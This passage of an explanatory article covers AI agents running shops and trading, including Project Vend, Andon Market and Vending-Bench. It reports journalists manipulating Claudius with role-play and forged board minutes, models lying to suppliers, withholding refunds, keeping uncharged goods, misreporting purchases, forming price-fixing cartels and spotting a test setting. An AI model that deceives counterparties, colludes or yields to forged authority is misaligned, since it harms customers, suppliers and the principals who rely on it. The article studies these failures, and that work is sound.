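Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. Seymour then cancelled the plan and apologised. No money changed hands, but it took little to start the trade. An agent with even a small positive threshold would have required some expected gain before taking on a contract outside its normal business.

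Other employees tried to buy gold bars for less than their market value. Gold is an attractive target because it is easy to resell. If the shop sells a bar worth $100 for $90, the buyer gains $10 and can repeat the trade as long as the shop keeps underpricing gold. This scheme works on any agent that can be talked into a bad price and doesn't compare that price with the market. Unlike a money pump, it doesn't require the agent to have cyclic preferences.

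### The Wall Street Journal tries it

By late 2025 Anthropic's staff were testing Claudius less, so the company invited journalists to try both versions. Joanna Stern, who hosted the machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, described the three-week trial in an article that To Vima republished. The first version, which ran on Sonnet 3.7, followed the rules strictly while only a few people were in its Slack channel. The newsroom then opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists.

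Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, took more than 140 messages to persuade Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. Claudius eventually announced a free-for-all that was supposed to last a day. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, then made up a company rule, told Claudius it was breaking it, and said it had to stop charging for goods. Claudius set every price to zero. Around the same time, it approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

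After a week the newsroom switched to the second version, which used Sonnet 4.5 and had a second agent, Seymour Cash, as manager. Seymour ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius rejected requests to lower prices. Long then produced a forged document describing the business as a public-benefit corporation with a duty to provide fun, along with fake board minutes in which the board had suspended all for-profit sales and Seymour's authority to approve decisions. The two agents discussed the documents, Seymour accepted them, and everything was free again.

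These losses differ from the discounts in Anthropic's office. The second version's mistake was to accept a stranger's word about what its principal wanted. If a real board had ordered the shop to stop charging, setting prices to zero would have been right. The agents needed a way to check who was entitled to give them orders. Better cost data would not have helped, since they already knew that free goods bring in no revenue.

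Something similar had happened inside Anthropic, during a vote to choose the manager's name. Without offering evidence, an employee convinced Claudius that a whole section of the company had voted for one proposal. Claudius then confused naming the manager with choosing one, and announced that a human employee had been elected chief executive. Petersson recalls another voter who was credited with the votes of 164,000 Apple employees.

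The newsroom trial suggests that the second version was better at resisting ordinary haggling, since it refused price cuts until someone forged a board decision. But the journalists had practised on the first version for a week and may simply have moved on to a stronger method, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much pressure each version could take.

### Helpfulness, missing tools, memory and the customers

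Anthropic's main explanation is that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. After the second phase, Anthropic wrote that the agents made business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". Petersson similarly says that when someone asks a helpful assistant for something free, the helpful answer is yes.

This fits the concessions better than inertia does. Claudius lowered prices for people who asked, although its instructions told it to make a profit. It was able to refuse people, and during the first phase it turned down orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. Assistants learn to refuse dangerous requests, but their training gives them much less reason to refuse a colleague who wants a cheaper snack. The newsroom's Claudius was less careful and offered to buy stun guns and cigarettes. Logan Graham,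 who heads the Anthropic team behind the project, told Stern that the model had fewer guardrails than the one Claude's users get.

Eagerness to please doesn't explain the Irn-Bru as easily, because a shopkeeper eager to please should have ordered the drink the customer wanted. It should also have lowered the price of the Coke Zero, which would have pleased the customer and probably brought in more sales. Deference may depend on the form of the request. Claudius could grant "Can I have 20% off?" immediately, whereas an offer for something it didn't stock required it to find a supplier, place an order and arrange delivery, so a polite reply was a quicker way to end the conversation.

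Missing tools explain well why Claudius sold the cubes below cost. It quoted prices without research in the first phase, and its quotes became more realistic once it had cost data and a required check. Andon Labs had kept the original set-up simple on purpose. In *Autonomous Organizations*, an August 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Petersson says Vending-Bench was meant to measure how close models were to being powerful agents, not to get the best performance out of them. The office shop inherited that design. A company that wanted to sell snacks would presumably have connected the price list to the invoices from the start.

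Claudius may have brought back the discount codes because its decision to abolish them was no longer in its context and it did not check its notes. It may also have remembered the plan but deferred to each new customer, or returned to its habit of granting discounts, which would be a kind of status quo bias. Researchers could separate poor memory from the other two explanations by including the plan in the agent's context each time a customer asks for a discount. The discounts would stop if memory was the problem and continue if the agent was deferring to customers or following its habit.

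Anthropic and Andon Labs suspected that the context window also contributed to the model's behavior in the newsroom. As instructions and conversations pile up, a model can lose track of its goals. That would help explain why Long needed 140 messages, although each message was also another attempt at persuasion.

Anthropic's employees began trying to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it, and journalists, if anything, try harder. Their persistence gave the agent more chances to grant discounts, though it doesn't explain why the agent agreed. The number of discounts is the number of requests multiplied by the share granted. If requests fell by half and the share granted fell from 80% to 32%, discounts would fall by 80%, as they did after Seymour's arrival, even though the agents had become only 60% less likely to agree. Anthropic says its staff had begun to tire of pressing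 for deals, so fewer requests may explain part of the drop.

Project Vend cannot rule out any of these explanations, because it was one business with no control group. Anthropic changed the model, the prompts, the tools and the management while customers were changing their behaviour, and it acknowledges there was no clean break between the phases. Deference seems the best explanation for the discounts and free goods, and ignorance of costs for most of the underpriced cubes. The remaining case, the Irn-Bru, is a single anecdote and may have been a one-off mistake.

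A controlled version would not be difficult to run. Researchers could set up copies of the same shop, some with cost data available to the agent and some without, and have scripted customers either buy at the posted price or ask for a discount. They could also add a version of the reversal test, in which some customers give a good reason to raise prices, and a deferential agent would agree to that too.

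### The office shop in 2026

In the Latent Space interview, published in June 2026, Backlund says the shop now runs on the latest Sonnet and Claudius is better at avoiding prices that are too low. Seymour needs to police it less and instead handles new projects, such as a mystery box to sell to customers. One of the interviewers described the shop as profitable, and neither founder objected.

Petersson went further in an interview for *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He said the machine was doing so well after six months that it became boring, and that he now doubts humans could do much better. He dates the success a little too early, since six months from the start was only about autumn 2025, and Anthropic was still reporting unreliable profits that December.

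Lichtenberg also describes a test in which about 25 of Fortune's editors and reporters tried to break a newer agent called Vendo. It refused orders for firearms and marijuana, and a forged letter on hotel notepaper did not work on it. Petersson's comments suggest that the letter was meant to obtain illegal goods, which the first Claudius would probably have refused as well, so its failure is weak evidence of progress since the fake board minutes. A forged instruction to cut prices would have been a better comparison. Vendo also lost track of several orders when dozens of requests came in together, and recorded items as bought when they were not.

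Petersson thinks newer models behave less like assistants because developers have trained them more heavily with reinforcement learning. Andon Labs' simulations offer some support for this. In Vending-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for a faulty product, reasoned that every dollar mattered, and never paid it. The agent was not too eager to please, although a principal should not want its customers treated this way either. If training can make a model this much less generous, the discounts that agents gave in 2025 were probably not a permanent problem.

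### A shop on Union Street

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a public shop in San Francisco managed by Luna, an agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the company signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff, whom Andon Labs formally employs. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post published under Luna's name, lists pricing and orders among the decisions Luna mostly makes without human input.

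The shop has no price tags. According to Shop Association, which retells a visit by the New York Times, the founders left them out so that customers would have to talk to Luna. A customer picks up a telephone receiver, names the item and hears the price, which seems an ideal setting for haggling. The prices on that visit were steep, including $28 for a mug and $10 for a bar of soap. Luna does not seem to share Claudius's habit of quoting too little, but these quotes don't show whether it would give a discount if a customer asked for one.

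Despite its high prices, the shop had not made a profit by August. *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store* put revenue at only $2,000 in the shop's early days and quotes Backlund's view that Luna can do each task but may lack a strategic element. One problem was excess stock, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has had similar trouble with stock. Willison (2026) quotes the company's account, in which its agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling. Both agents misjudged what the goods were worth to the business, without any customer talking them into the purchases. This suggests that making an agent less deferential would not be enough to make it a good shopkeeper.

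Accounts of Andon Market call for some caution. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, an article for the local news site SFist, Barmann (2026) saw no clear purpose for the shop except to market Andon Labs. Funny failures and dramatic firsts attract more attention than a week of sensible pricing, so published incidents are a poor guide to how often an agent goes wrong.

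The incident that attracted the most attention concerned staff attendance rather than prices, but it resembles the abandoned plan to end discounts. Luna had written an attendance policy for the staff. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but for months Luna only gave warnings and arranged extra training. In a blog post quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Andon Labs said that it had to remind Luna to act and that the handbook had "disappeared" from the agent's memory. Petersson thought a human boss would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner.

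Keeping the employee was the status quo, so the delay could be inertia. It could equally be leniency like that Claudius showed its customers, or the result of losing the policy. The delay ended when Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and then assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. The reminder restored the missing policy, but Andon Labs also hinted at an answer by asking about the employee's fit. An agent inclined to agree with whoever spoke last might have recommended dismissal without the policy.

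## Overpaying suppliers and breaking budgets

Claudius lost money mainly by selling too cheaply, but a shopkeeper's agent also has to buy stock. It does so with its principal's money, and the seller gains if the agent overpays. Researchers have studied how agents buy in a simulated vending business, where an agent deals with wholesalers for a year, and in negotiations over single purchases with a fixed budget.

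### A year with a vending machine

Andon Labs modelled the office shop on a simulation, and *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version. An agent gets $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It searches the internet for suppliers, orders by email and moves goods from storage to the machine. Sales depend on price, season, weather and the day of the week. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

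Andon Labs added dishonest suppliers in this version. Some quote unreasonable prices or use bait-and-switch tactics, attracting a buyer with one offer and then substituting a worse one. Honest suppliers also try to charge as much as they can. Deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds.

The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs, so unsold stock doesn't count. The machine's location costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay this fee for more than 10 days in a row. An agent that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days. The status quo therefore loses money, unlike in most negotiation games, where an agent can refuse every deal without losing money.

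Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published in September, gives these averages:

| Model | Final balance | Gain on the initial $500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $15,015 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $13,928 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $10,682 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $10,037 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $9,119 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,735 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | $4,922 |
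| Grok 4.3 | $35 | −$465 |

The best score has risen by about $822 a month, although Opus 5.5 earned less than the older Opus 5. That difference is slightly smaller than Andon Labs' margin of error for Opus 5, so it may be due to chance.

### What the agents paid

According to Andon Labs, the best models tend to get good prices, either by haggling persistently or by finding better suppliers. The final balance doesn't show how much an agent overpaid, because it also depends on what the agent stocked, what it charged and whether it kept the machine full, so individual purchases are better evidence of overpaying. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* classifies the benchmark as a test of reliability over long tasks.

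In one run, Opus 5.5 paid its supplier $1.35 per soda after the supplier refused its request for a discount. It then told a second supplier that it was already paying the discounted price of $1.00, and the second supplier matched it. For an agent that buys 100 sodas a week, the 35-cent difference adds up to about $1,800 a year, a fifth of Opus 5.5's average balance.

In another run, Opus 5.5 estimated that it was paying about 1.2 times the benchmark value of each product. To try to lower this to 0.95 times, it lied to a new supplier, saying that its previous distributor had charged roughly that much. For example, it claimed to have paid $0.95 for a can of Coca-Cola, when the real price was about $1.20.

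Agents can also overpay each other. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can trade, but they are scored separately. The website Claude World describes a game in which Claude Opus 4.6 steered rivals towards expensive suppliers and sold stock to GPT-5.2, which badly needed it, at markups of 22% to 75%. At the highest markup, an item that cost Opus $1.00 would cost GPT-5.2 $1.75. If GPT-5.2 could resell it for $2.50, buying it would still be more profitable than leaving the machine empty, despite the poor price.

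Caution can lead to overpaying too. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, ranked only 12th in November. It haggled weakly, and its orders were too small to qualify for wholesale prices. It also recognised it was in a test and recalled details from the benchmark's research paper. When a supplier went out of business, it suspected a set-up. An agent that suspects its suppliers are fake may have good reason to order little, so this result may not carry over to a real business.

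### One car, five budgets

Limits are easier to study in a single purchase. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, collected 100 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. They looked up the retail prices and had GPT-4o estimate the wholesale prices. The buyer and seller agents both knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale price. The researchers told the buyer to pay as little as possible and never exceed its budget, and the seller to charge as much as possible and never sell below wholesale.

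Nine models each bought from and sold to every model, including themselves. The researchers used 50 of the products and five budgets, which makes 2,250 negotiations per buyer model. One entry in their data is a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and a wholesale price of $21,596. Its five budgets would be:

| Budget rule | Amount | Prices that respect both limits |
|---|---|---|
| 120% of retail | $32,394 | $21,596 to $32,394 |
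| Retail | $26,995 | $21,596 to $26,995 |
| Halfway between retail and wholesale | $24,295.50 | $21,596 to $24,295.50 |
| Wholesale | $21,596 | $21,596 only |
| 80% of wholesale | $17,276.80 | None |

When the buyer has the lowest budget, any sale breaks at least one agent's instructions, so the two should not make a deal. If they settle on $19,000, for example, the seller loses $2,596 and the buyer exceeds its budget by about $1,723.

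### Over budget, below cost and above the list price

Most models usually kept to their limits. The table gives the share of all negotiations in which each model broke them.

| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
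| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

Buyers exceeded their budgets only at the three budget levels below the retail price, so a principal whose budget is below retail faces the greater risk. Violation rates at those three levels must have averaged five thirds of the rates in the table, or about 20% for Qwen2.5-7B and 5% for o4-mini.

The lowest rates may partly reflect measurement error. GPT-4o judged from the latest messages whether the buyer had agreed, and took the price from the seller's messages. If a buyer sounded agreeable while asking for a lower price, GPT-4o could have recorded a purchase at the seller's price. Even a few such errors would matter for GPT-4o mini, whose 0.36% rate is only about eight negotiations.

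Buyers using GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 and both Qwen models sometimes stayed within a generous budget but paid more than the retail price. This often happened after the seller asked for the budget early in the conversation. The buyer revealed it, the seller quoted a price near it, and the buyer agreed. A buyer with the largest budget that pays $28,000 for the Camry has $4,394 left but has paid $1,005 more than the retail price. Software that blocks payments above the budget would not stop this purchase.

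Buyers also settled sooner when they had more to spend. When the budget was at or above the retail price, they tended to accept any offer below it instead of haggling for less. The average discount differed by nearly 9 percentage points between budgets, or about $2,400 on the Camry. Some of this gap would exist even if all buyers haggled equally hard, because a buyer with $24,295.50 needs a discount of at least 10% to stay within budget.

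Other negotiations reached deadlock, which Zhu and colleagues define as 30 rounds without an agreement or an explicit refusal. Typically, the buyer kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its final price. Deadlock was most common among weaker buyers with low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B. It wastes computing time, but the principal keeps its money. No deal is also the right outcome when no price suits both sides.

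Long negotiations can also give a noisy agent more opportunities to make a costly mistake. If a buyer has a 1% chance in each round of accepting a price above its budget, it has a 26% chance of doing so at least once in 30 rounds. An agent that ends hopeless talks early avoids most of that risk.

### What a weaker agent costs

Zhu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong negotiator and compared prices across the 39 cases that every pairing had completed. Replacing R1 with GPT-3.5 or one of the Qwen models raised the average payment by 1% to 2% when the replacement was the buyer and lowered it by 7% to 14% when it was the seller.

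The paper describes the lower payments as a loss of up to 14% in the seller's earnings, but they are revenue, and the loss of profit is much larger. Applying the average discounts to the Camry shows why:

| Buyer | Seller | Discount | Price | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.11% | $25,346 | $3,750 |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.99% | $26,188 | $4,592 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.35% | $22,311 | $715 |

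The weak buyer pays $842 more for the car. The weak seller gives up about $3,030, or 81% of its profit.

In the full experiment, the seller's model also affected the discount more than the buyer's did. The average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points across sellers when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, but by only 2.6 points across buyers when GPT-3.5 was the seller. This may be partly because knowing when to stop mattered more for the sellers, since only they knew the wholesale price.

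Models that scored higher on a general knowledge test negotiated better (a correlation of 0.93), and better negotiators had fewer of these failures. But general ability does not fully predict negotiating performance. In later games with newer models, Ríos and colleagues found a large gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which they describe as close on general benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that tended to earn more than its opponents as both buyer and seller.

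### Mistaken facts or eagerness to close?

Not all of these losses imply a low switching threshold. An agent that doesn't check the market price may mistake a bad offer for a good one and accept it even with a positive threshold. This is a risk in Vending-Bench, where the agent has to find out for itself what a case of soda should cost.

It can't explain why Zhu and colleagues' buyers paid more than the retail price, because that price was in their instructions. They may instead have treated the budget as the product's value. If the Camry seems to be worth $32,394, paying $28,000 looks like a gain of $4,394. That would still be a mistake about the size of the gain, and it would also explain the early settlements.

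An agent can also lose track of its budget or a supplier's price. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the benchmark, gives the agent's context limit as 69,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. Beyond that limit, the software trims the context, so the agent may lose a supplier's price that it hasn't written down. The buyer in Zhu and colleagues' experiment was less likely to lose its budget this way, because the messages were short and the budget was part of its instructions. A weak model may still have failed to use the budget. Researchers could test this by repeating the budget before every reply.

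False statements also cause errors of fact. The supplier matched the $1.00 price that Opus 5.5 had invented because it believed it had to do so to win the order. Matching the price might have been sensible if the claim had been true. A higher threshold would offer some protection, but checking the claim would address the cause.

Only eagerness to close a deal implies a negative threshold. The best evidence for this eagerness comes from the lowest budget, where no permitted price existed. Qwen2.5-7B sold below cost in up to 18.5% of these cases. Even o4-mini occasionally did so, though it never sold below cost at any other budget. The sellers knew the wholesale price, so ignorance of the cost is not a good explanation.

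Choice noise could also produce some below-cost sales, but it should make a seller miss good deals too. GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B completed more deals than average at every budget and made small profits. This pattern fits a negative threshold better than noise alone, although a seller that deferred to its customers would produce it too.

### Are newer models harder to cheat?

Newer models seem better at noticing when a source is unreliable. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based on reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the liar by comparing them, but nobody told it that a scout might be lying.

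As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 0.62, while Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. A buyer could similarly compare quotes from several suppliers. But the scouts followed a script, whereas a dishonest supplier can change its story when the agent stops trusting it.

The vending scores support the same conclusion only weakly, because a higher balance may come from better stock or prices. Progress has also been uneven, as Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but made less money. Anthropic's system card for the model lists robustness against adversarial agents as a weakness, so honesty may not have been the main reason it made less.

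### Lying to suppliers and fixing prices

Several newer models have cheated the businesses they deal with. Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from that company, although it was also buying from competitors, and got a 40% price cut. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes an agent that invented a competing quote and planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers, and it also kept goods they had not charged it for.

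Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. This matters because models often misremember prices. GPT-6 Astra has the highest balance and never lied, so lying isn't necessary for a high score.

Price-fixing harms customers instead of suppliers. Anthropic tested for it with a Bertrand game, in which sellers of the same product compete on price and, in theory, undercut each other until the price is close to cost. Anthropic gave three to eight agents identical wholesale prices and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

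Without private messages, the agents used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but competing sellers may also charge identical prices, so the evidence for collusion depends on how far above cost the prices stayed.

Agents in the Arena formed cartels and sometimes undercut them. Opus 4.6 persuaded all three rivals to charge $2.50 for most products and $3.00 for water. In a July 2026 game, the agents were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). The others agreed, and Sol immediately dropped its own price to $2.14.

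Sol's rivals were wrong to trust a promise that Sol had an incentive to break. Suppose three machines split 300 customers equally when they charge the same price, but the cheapest machine gets all the customers when prices differ. If all three charge $2.15, each sells 100 bottles and makes a $65 profit. If Sol charges a cent less, it sells all 300 and makes $192, while its rivals sell nothing until they react.

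The Japanese technology site TechFeed reported that Sol finished that round with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. Opus 5 also identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, a US competition law, but later moved towards similar arrangements.

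Collusion does not seem to increase steadily with newer models. Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than its predecessors, while Fable 5 formed them in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about 30 times and never took part, but it lied to suppliers and refused customers refunds.

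## Holding on, refusing to trade and trading in circles

Most of the bad deals in shops and negotiations came from agents that agreed too easily. An agent with status quo bias would lose money for its principal less visibly, by passing up profitable trades. Some of the car negotiations ended without a deal, but often no price would have suited both sides. Auction experiments are more informative because the researchers set every reservation price and so know which trades should have happened.

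### A market where both sides name prices

In a double auction, buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and everyone can see the highest bid and the lowest ask. The gap between these two prices is the spread. A buyer can wait, post a higher bid, or cross the spread by accepting the lowest ask. A seller can wait, post a lower ask, or cross the spread by accepting the highest bid. Most large stock exchanges work this way.

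In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith showed that people learn to trade well under these rules, even though each knows only their own reservation price. Over a few rounds, prices approach the competitive equilibrium, the price at which buyers want as many units as sellers will supply. At this price, traders can earn the largest possible total surplus.

Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with language-model agents in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*. Each market had 11 buyers and 11 sellers, with reservation prices from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. Six buyers would pay $2 or more and six sellers would accept $2 or less, so the equilibrium was six trades at $2, with a total surplus of $7.50. Every agent could trade one unit in each of five rounds. The software picked agents at random, up to 300 times a round, and let each post a price that improved on the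 best one so far.

The table averages trades and surplus over the five rounds and ten runs per model. Price scatter is the typical distance of prices from $2, as a percentage of $2.

| Traders | Trades per round | Share of possible surplus | Price scatter, round 1 | Price scatter, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0 | 53% | 20.1% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.3 | 70% | 24.7% | 28.1% |
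| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.8 | 87% | 27.6% | 11.7% |
| Smith's human traders | 5.6 | not given | 11.8% | 3.5% |

GPT-5.4's markets left almost half of the surplus unclaimed. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini did best and traded about as often as Smith's participants, though at more scattered prices. The comparison with people uses only prices and the number of trades, because the paper gives no surplus figure for the human market.

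The agents mostly improved on the standing price by one cent at a time. Closing a $1 gap this way takes 100 turns, a third of the round, but the equilibrium requires six trades. Gemini's agents accepted the other side's price when the gap was still about 50 cents. GPT-5.4's agents usually waited until it had almost closed, and many rounds ended before that happened.

Buyers and sellers also behaved differently, although the market was symmetrical. With GPT-5.4 mini, over 90% of sellers' price improvements were one cent, while nearly 40% of buyers' improvements were more than 25 cents.

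GPT-5.4's refusals look a little like a positive switching threshold, but its agents also made offers that don't fit one. A seller with a cost of $0.75 that ignores a bid of $1.75 gives up a certain gain of $1. Yet when the other side had posted the first price of the experiment, GPT-5.4's agents nearly always opened at exactly their own reservation price. Trading at that price gains nothing, so an agent that demanded even a small gain would not have offered it.

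Struski and colleagues call this anchoring on the first offer. The agents may instead have copied their own limit, which the prompt repeated at every turn. Either way, they made offers that gave up the whole surplus but refused profitable offers from others.

Gemini was the only model whose reasoning the researchers could read. Its reasoning used more words about strategy and position when it moved its price by a cent, and more words about urgency and securing a deal when it accepted a trade. This fits an agent that holds out for a better price, then accepts a trade rather than risk missing one, although a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its choices.

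Telling agents when they have one last chance to trade would help distinguish holding out for a better price from inertia. The instructions mentioned a limit on orders but didn't say what it was, so the agents had no clear deadline. An agent that knows it has one turn left has nothing to gain from holding out and should accept any profitable price, but inertia might still lead it to refuse.

### Too much information

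Another approach is to change what the agents know and keep the goods the same. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten models. In its auction, three buyers and three sellers each named one price without seeing the others' prices, and could not revise it. The software paired the highest bid with the lowest ask, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint of their two prices if the bid was at least as high as the ask, and trading stopped at the first pair that did not meet this condition.

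In one condition, the agents knew how the buyers ranked by value and how the sellers ranked by cost. In another, they also knew everyone's exact figures. The exact figures lowered the share of the possible surplus that the agents obtained:

| Model | Rankings only | Exact values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
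| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

The auction still paired suitable buyers and sellers. With Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, the pairs could have earned more than 99% of the surplus if they had all traded, but their prices prevented it. With every model, sellers asked for prices further above their costs, and with every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash, buyers bid further below their values. Suppose a lamp costs the seller $30 and is worth $70 to the buyer. The seller learns the buyer's value and asks $60, while the buyer learns the seller's cost and bids $40. Either price would leave both better off, but they don't trade because the ask is higher than the bid, and $40 of surplus is lost.

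Attachment to the goods explains this poorly. A seller attached to a lamp should be about as reluctant to sell it whether or not it is told the buyer's value. If attachment works as a fixed threshold, it should also block the most trades where the surplus is small. When each side demands a gain of at least $2, they cannot make a trade with a surplus of $3 but can easily make one with a surplus of $40. In the experiment, exact information reduced the number of trades in wide-margin markets for nine of the ten models, and increased it in narrow-margin markets for several.

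A separate game provides further evidence that the agents were holding out for a larger share. In it, one buyer and one seller could answer each other's offers for a single item. With four messages, exact information about the other side's limit raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93.3%. With six, it raised Grok 4.7's from 80% to 100%. If the agents had simply preferred to keep what they had, there is no obvious reason why this information would have made them more willing to trade.

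The agents often agreed to very uneven terms. With exact information and only two messages, GPT-5.1's sellers kept 97.3% of the surplus when they made the offer and 0.4% when the buyer made it. A seller that accepts almost nothing above its cost has a threshold close to zero.

Claude Sonnet 5 went further and tried to accept offers that would have left it worse off than no deal. It did so in 8.9% of negotiations when it had only its own figure and the general range of values and costs, but never when it had exact information.

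Erdogan and colleagues also gave agents starting stocks of two resources to exchange. Each agent preferred the resource that the other had in abundance, so keeping the original stock was a mistake. When GPT-6 Sol's agents knew which resource the other side preferred, they obtained 97.7% of the possible gains, so attachment to their original stocks could have reduced their gains only slightly. When they knew the exact values, they obtained 90.8% and made more counteroffers that increased their own gain but reduced the total.

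Agents that lack information can look reluctant to trade. In one example, two Sonnet 5 agents that didn't know each other's preferences swapped one unit of each resource and gained half of what was possible. Once they knew each other's rankings, they swapped two units of each and gained the maximum.

### Selling winners and keeping losers

Human investors tend to sell shares that have risen since they bought them and keep shares that have fallen. Economists call this the disposition effect. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) looked for it in simulated stock markets with agents built on 14 models, including DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o mini.

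Most of the markets had 20 agents, all running on the same model. Each agent began with 100 units of cash and four shares, and traded for 20 periods after three practice rounds. Each period, cash earned 5% interest and each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0, with equal probability. A share's fundamental value was 14, the price at which the average dividend of 0.7 matches the 5% interest on cash. In each period, the agents wrote down their plans, forecast future prices and submitted orders. The software then set the single price at which the most shares would change hands.

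The researchers compared the latest market price with the average price each agent had paid. Agents whose shares showed a gain were significantly more likely to offer more shares for sale than they tried to buy. This remained true after the researchers accounted for each agent's price forecasts, so expecting the price to fall soon does not fully explain the selling.

The disposition effect is attachment to a purchase price rather than to a holding. If two agents each hold a share worth 15, but one paid 12 and the other paid 18, they have the same status quo, because each keeps its share if it does nothing. Attachment to the holding should make both agents resist selling, whereas the disposition effect tends to make the agent that paid 12 sell and the agent that paid 18 hold. The purchase price is a past number that affects the choice, much as an anchor does.

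Some of the measured effect may be good trading. The agents received their first four shares for free, so the researchers set the purchase price of those shares at 14, the fundamental value. An agent that never bought another share therefore showed a gain exactly when the shares were overpriced and it should have been selling. Taking the agents' forecasts into account doesn't fully remove this problem. An agent that expects the price to stay at 20 would earn an average of 3.5% from dividends, so it should still sell and earn 5% on the cash. A cleaner test would compare agents that faced the same price in the same market but had bought at different prices.

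The same experiment contains evidence against inertia. The agents changed their holdings strongly in line with their own forecasts, which human investors often fail to do. Ouyang and Sui point out that each agent wrote its forecast just before placing its orders, so the forecast may have worked like an instruction. An agent that doesn't have to write a forecast might trade less actively.

Stated prices don't suggest an attachment to holdings either. The reversed gap between selling and buying prices that Tak and colleagues found in Qwen3 also appeared in other reasoning models and under other wordings of the task.

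### Experiments that come close to a swap test

No published study appears to have given trading agents goods at random and offered them swaps in every direction. The nearest evidence comes from a game in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), in which three players each started with ten chips of every colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone. Each player's values for the other colours were private and set at random between 10 cents and $1. The players took turns proposing swaps, nine in all, and the others accepted or refused.

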